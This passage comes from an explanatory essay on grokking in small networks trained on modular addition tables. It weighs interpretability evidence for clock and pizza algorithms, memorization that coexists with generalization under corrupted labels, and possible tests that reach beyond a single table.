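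The opposite test removed the waves by blocking the ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each wave, that carry them from the network's middle layer to its output. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the roughly 4.7 that a network would get by rating all 113 answers equally likely. Four more networks with other random seeds gave similar results. Each used three or four waves, with different frequencies, and removing the waves raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11.

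Nanda and colleagues found that by the end of training, the network used the clock algorithm even for cells whose answers it had once memorized. They deleted the five waves from the output and measured the loss on the training cells alone. Early in training, the deletion barely raised the loss because the network was relying on stored answers. It raised the loss more and more as the clock algorithm formed, although the ordinary training loss stayed flat.

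On this view, "algorithm" has its everyday meaning of a fixed series of steps that turns any input into its answer. The steps here are known, their intermediate results can be measured, and disrupting a step makes the answers wrong.

### How far the inspection evidence reaches

Zhong and colleagues looked inside many more networks and found that they were less uniform. They trained on a random 80% of the table modulo 59 and kept only the runs that got every held-out cell right, which was most of them. This is a much easier test than the 30% split, because a network that memorized the training cells and could swap operands would get about 80% of the held-out cells right.

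The pizza procedure that some of these networks use has a built-in weakness. It works from the midpoint between the points for a and b. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints lie at the centre of the circle, so the procedure can't tell the two sums apart, although one is 8 and the other is 10. The formula for its scores shows the same thing:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

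The pizza algorithm's score is the clock algorithm's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the operands. This factor shrinks towards zero when the operands are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting all but one circle from a pizza network's number vectors. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got no sums right at certain values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while a clock network reduced to three circles still got every sum right.

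A pizza network thus reaches full accuracy by combining several procedures that each fail on some sums. The combination can still count as an algorithm, since many established algorithms combine unreliable parts, but it differs from the one Nanda and colleagues found.

The more serious problem for the yes answer is that its evidence comes from only some of the networks that fill in their tables. Among the one-layer networks with perfect held-out accuracy in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34% arranged their numbers in clean circles. For networks with two, three and four layers, the shares were 10%, 12% and 6%. The others placed the numbers along lines or on more complicated curves, and the team left analyzing those procedures to later work. The cut-off for a clean circle was strict, so some of these networks may use blurred versions of the same waves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract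 Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the apparently different solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm. If that is right, the evidence applies to more networks than these percentages suggest. Until someone inspects the others, though, weight inspection supports the yes answer only for particular networks.

### The case for no

Power and colleagues describe training on part of a table as filling in its blanks, "much like solving a Sudoku puzzle". The comparison counts against the idea that the trained network has learned an algorithm, because a person who can solve Sudokus can solve a new one, while a grokked network can't fill in another table without new training. The training procedure corresponds to the solver, and the trained network corresponds to the finished grid.

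The network also accepts only a fixed set of inputs. If it is trained modulo 113, it has one vector for each number from 0 to 112 and one output for each possible answer. It has no vector for 113 or 5,000, so it can't be tested on sums that include them. The modulus is fixed too. The angles stored in the weights are multiples of 2π/113, so each wave in the clock algorithm completes a whole number of turns in 113 steps. The network has no separate quantity that represents the modulus, and no input can change it.

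Parts of the clock algorithm are lookup tables. The network has to look up the angle of each operand, and Nanda and colleagues point out that the attention scores the numbers receive are "just a lookup table" with 113 entries. On this account, training replaced a table of 12,769 answers with a few much shorter tables and a rule for combining them.

One of Power and colleagues' harder operations shows how much a network can memorize and still be said to generalize. The operation divides x by y modulo 97 if y is odd, and subtracts y from x if y is even. The network generalized on this table. But arithmetic modulo 97 doesn't separate odd from even numbers. For example, adding 1 to 96 gives 0, and both are even. Under symbol encoding, where each number is just an arbitrary symbol, the network can learn whether a given y is odd or even only from the cells in that y's column. Whatever procedure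 it found must therefore include a memorized list that sorts the 97 symbols into two groups.

Like the network, the adder in a 64-bit processor accepts only a closed list of inputs, and its modulus, 2⁶⁴, is fixed in the wiring, yet we don't conclude that it merely stores sums. If a closed list ruled out an algorithm in the network, it would rule one out in most arithmetic hardware as well.

The comparison is limited, however. An adder handles numbers digit by digit, so an engineer can extend it by adding copies of the same small circuit without changing the existing ones. A clock network has no part that could be copied to get from modulus 113 to 127, because every angle would have to change. The adder's design therefore works for numbers of any length, whereas the network's weights work for only one table. Which of these should be called an algorithm is partly a matter of definition, but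 someone who hears that a network "learned modular addition" may expect the general method, which the experiments don't test for.

### What the held-out cells rule out

The middle position is based on the table being finite. Once a network answers all p² cells correctly, we can learn nothing more about the network by testing it on the table. A clock network, a pizza network and a stored copy of the complete table would all give the same answers.

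High accuracy on held-out cells rules out a network that only stored its training cells, because it never received the missing answers. It is much weaker evidence against a network that combines a stored table with a shortcut. How much a shortcut can achieve depends on the split. For example, a memorizer that looks up b + a when a + b is missing succeeds only if b + a was in the training set. So a score is informative only when compared with what the best shortcut would get on the same cells.

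An average can also hide a systematic gap. Suppose a pizza-like network modulo 59 fails whenever the operands differ by 29 in either direction. It would fail on 118 of the 3,481 cells, so its accuracy on a random held-out set would be about 96.6%, which passes a 95% cut-off. Listing the accuracy for each value of a − b would reveal the failure. Zhong and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring 100%, but many experiments accept less.

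A high score also applies to only one trained network. The same architecture and training procedure can fail with different training cells, so the score doesn't support the general claim that "transformers learn modular addition."

### Does a late rise count against the network?

Tian and colleagues offer a different reason for doubt. They see both a late rise in test accuracy and outright memorization as signs that the training cells carry too little information for a network of that size, and conclude that grokking is "not necessarily evidence of a hidden ability".

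Adding data is sensible advice for anyone who needs reliable results, because runs that grok late are often close to failing.

But the delay describes how training went, not what the network had learned by the end. In Tian and colleagues' own scheme, prompt and late generalization both end in the overlap of the two low-loss regions and differ only in the route, so the scheme gives no reason to expect the final networks to differ.

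Results from Nanda and colleagues support the same conclusion. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together. The team still found variants of the clock algorithm across different training fractions, including those where test loss fell without a delay. It would be hard to tell from the finished weights alone which networks had grokked.

A shortage of data could still affect the final network if the rule it learns is incomplete, as in the semi-grokked runs of Varma and colleagues, which settled at middling accuracy. In that case the accuracy is the evidence, and the delay adds no more.

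### Networks that memorize and generalize at once

Experiments with deliberately wrong training answers show that a network can both memorize and generalize, so the two labels are not mutually exclusive. The wrong answers are chosen at random and follow no rule, so a network that reproduces them must have stored them. The share of these wrong answers it reproduces measures memorization directly, while accuracy on held-out cells, which keep their true answers, measures generalization.

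In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on half of the addition table after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without explicit regularization, the networks reproduced nearly all of their training answers, including the wrong ones, and still scored close to 100% on the held-out cells. If the training set gave 3 + 4 as 50 and 4 + 3 was held out, such a network would answer 50 for 3 + 4 and almost certainly 7 for 4 + 3.

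This makes the held-out test much harder to pass by a shortcut. A network that memorized the training cells and filled in the others by swapping the operands would copy the false answers too. With half the table in training and 35% of those cells corrupted, it would get only about a third of the held-out cells right, so these networks can't have been relying on that shortcut.

Doshi and colleagues then looked for the neurons responsible. For each neuron they broke its weights down into waves, with strengths $\tilde{u}_k$, and measured how concentrated they were:

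$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde{u}_k|^4}{\left(\sum_k |\tilde{u}_k|^2\right)^2}.$$

This number, the inverse participation ratio, is 1 if a single wave makes up all the weights and 1/p if the weights are spread evenly over all the waves. In the networks that did both jobs, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high values and one with low. Removing neurons in order from the lowest value up lowered accuracy on the corrupted cells but left held-out accuracy high. Removing them from the highest value down did the reverse. The network had in effect split into neurons that stored the corrupted cells and neurons that computed the rule.

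With weight decay or dropout, most of the storing neurons disappeared. The networks then gave the true answers even for corrupted cells, so they scored about 65% on their training answers and 100% on the held-out ones. None of the four learning phases covers a run that scores low on its training cells and high on the held-out ones.

Weight decay alone can move a network through all of these outcomes. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on 80% of the table modulo 113, with 10% of the training answers corrupted, and changed only the weight decay:

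| Weight decay | Correct training cells | Corrupted training cells | Held-out cells | Label under the usual cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorized | About 0% | Memorized |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorized | Nearly 100% | Generalized |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Ignored | High | None, since training accuracy is about 90% |
| 0.001 | Not learned | Not learned | Low | Confusion |

The network with weight decay 0.0001 is labeled "generalized", although it memorized about 1,000 false answers. There is a stronger case that the network with 0.0005 learned only addition, but it has no label because it did not reproduce the false answers. The first row also conflicts with the results of Doshi and colleagues, whose networks generalized without weight decay. The two teams used different activation and loss functions, and either difference might explain the conflict.

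### A rule hidden behind a bad score

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* describes networks whose held-out scores, unlike the scores in those experiments, didn't show that they had learned the rule. The training set was half of the table modulo 113, and in the most extreme runs 80% of its answers were wrong, leaving about 1,280 correct cells (a tenth of the table) and roughly 5,100 false ones. Networks with ReLU activations, the type used in most grokking experiments, appeared to fail on the held-out cells.

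The experimenters then found the strongest wave in each neuron's output weights and removed everything else from its input and output weights. After this filtering, the networks filled in the held-out cells almost perfectly. With only the removed parts, the networks could still reproduce many of the false answers but generalized poorly. So a network that would count as a memorizer under the usual test contained a nearly complete procedure for addition, but the stored exceptions interfered with it.

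One might worry that the filter put the rule there itself, since it keeps exactly the ingredient that the clock algorithm needs. That is unlikely. A neuron with a single wave adds

$$\cos(w(a+b-c) + \varphi_a + \varphi_b - \varphi_c)$$

to the score of answer c, up to other terms, where the φs are the starting points of its waves for the two operands and the answer. The contributions peak together at the right answer only if $\varphi_a + \varphi_b = \varphi_c$ for most neurons. Filtering doesn't change the starting points. In a network with random weights they would be unrelated, and the contributions would cancel. In the trained networks they matched closely, so training must have lined them up.

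The filter depends on the experimenters knowing what to look for. They also tried sorting whole neurons into a memorizing group and a generalizing group without assuming anything about waves, but this helped much less. In these networks, unlike those of Doshi and colleagues, single neurons seem to store both part of the rule and part of the exceptions. If nobody knew a task's rule, an experimenter would have no filter to apply, and the network would appear to have only memorized.

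Stopping training early wouldn't separate the rule from the exceptions either, because the networks fitted the false answers faster than the true ones in the first epochs. Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the table. Two training cells that share an operand and an answer reinforce each other early in training. A correct addition table has no such pairs, because each answer occurs once per row and column, but random answers create some by chance.

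These results make it hard to answer with a simple yes or no. A network can learn an algorithm but use it for only some cells, or learn one that is barely evident in its answers. It is more precise to ask which cells the network computes with the algorithm and which it has memorized.

### Tests that go beyond one table

The objections in the "no" case concern things that no split of a single table can test. Power and colleagues note that earlier work on algorithmic tasks mostly gave networks unlimited data and often tested them on longer inputs. They instead studied a small, fixed set of equations, which made the experiments fast and the held-out set complete, but their results don't show how a network would handle inputs outside that set.

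*Learning to Grok*, a 2024 paper by He, Doshi and colleagues, tests a network on rules it did not see in training. Each rule has the form z = ax + by modulo p, and each pair (a, b) gives a different rule with its own table. The network sees some worked examples of one rule and must answer a new sum under that rule. Modulo 5, for instance, the examples "x = 1, y = 0 gives 2" and "x = 0, y = 1 gives 3" fix the rule as 2x + 3y, so x = 1, y = 1 gives 0.

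The experimenters trained transformers on some of the rules and tested them on others. The transformers succeeded on unseen rules only when they had at least two layers and the number of training rules was large enough. In deeper networks, this ability appeared and then faded with further training, so whether a network was judged to generalize again depended on when training stopped.

Passing this test would show that the weights hold a procedure for working out a rule from examples, which a completed grid can't show. It would also answer the Sudoku objection fairly directly, because the trained network would solve new grids without retraining. The modulus and the list of symbols are still fixed, though, and the problem of choosing what to hold out now applies to rules. The rule 3x + 2y is the rule 2x + 3y with its inputs swapped, so if one is in training and the other is held out, a network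 could pass by swapping operands, just as it can with mirror pairs. A careful split would put such rules on the same side.

Retraining a network on a different table tests whether the training procedure can adapt to that table. The network design that Wang and colleagues used in their weight-decay experiment also learned a table for XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. Its neurons took on a different family of patterns, which the team had derived beforehand from the training data. This is good evidence that the procedure adapts, but each trained network still handles only one table.

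To test whether a network has learned modular addition in general, an experimenter could train it on tables for many moduli and test it on a modulus left out of training. Each modulus couldn't have its own symbol, because the new one's symbol would be untrained, like the symbol for an operand missing from the training cells. The experimenter would have to write the modulus in digits or let the network infer it from examples. If the network passed, this would show that its procedure takes the modulus as an input, which would remove the objection that the modulus is fixed in the weights.

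If numbers are written as digits, a network trained on operands below 97 can be tested on larger ones, such as 150 + 20 modulo 97, which is 73. It would have to add and then reduce the result, whereas a clock network only looks up angles. Testing still longer numbers would show whether the network can repeat a step as many times as the input requires, as the schoolbook method does. The 64-bit adder's design has this ability, but the clock network does not. Pretrained Llama-2-7B scored poorly on six-digit sums in experiments by Hu and colleagues, which gives reason for caution.

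A failure on longer numbers would be harder to interpret than a pass. A network might have the right procedure for each digit but lose track of positions in a long input, so the failure wouldn't show that it lacks the rule for adding.

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers et al., 2020) gives a method for building hard train-test splits in a controlled way. The experimenter breaks each example into its basic parts and the ways those parts combine, then keeps the parts about equally common in training and test while making the combinations as different as possible. Keysers and colleagues tested three network designs on turning questions into database queries. All three did worse as the combinations diverged, although the parts stayed familiar.

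The method doesn't transfer directly to a plain operation table. Each cell is a unique pair of operands, so every held-out cell is already a new combination. All splits would look equally hard unless the experimenter first grouped the numbers, for example by range, as leave-square-out does. Longer expressions avoid this problem. A network could train on sums such as (a + b) + c and products such as a × b, then be tested on (a + b) × c, where only the arrangement of the symbols and operations would be new.

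Passing that test would show that the network can feed the result of addition into another operation. The usual grokking experiment does not require this, because the network's answer is the last thing it computes. A pass would also be the most useful kind of evidence for treating these small networks as models of how larger systems learn procedures, since a procedure that works only as the final step on one grid is of little use elsewhere.
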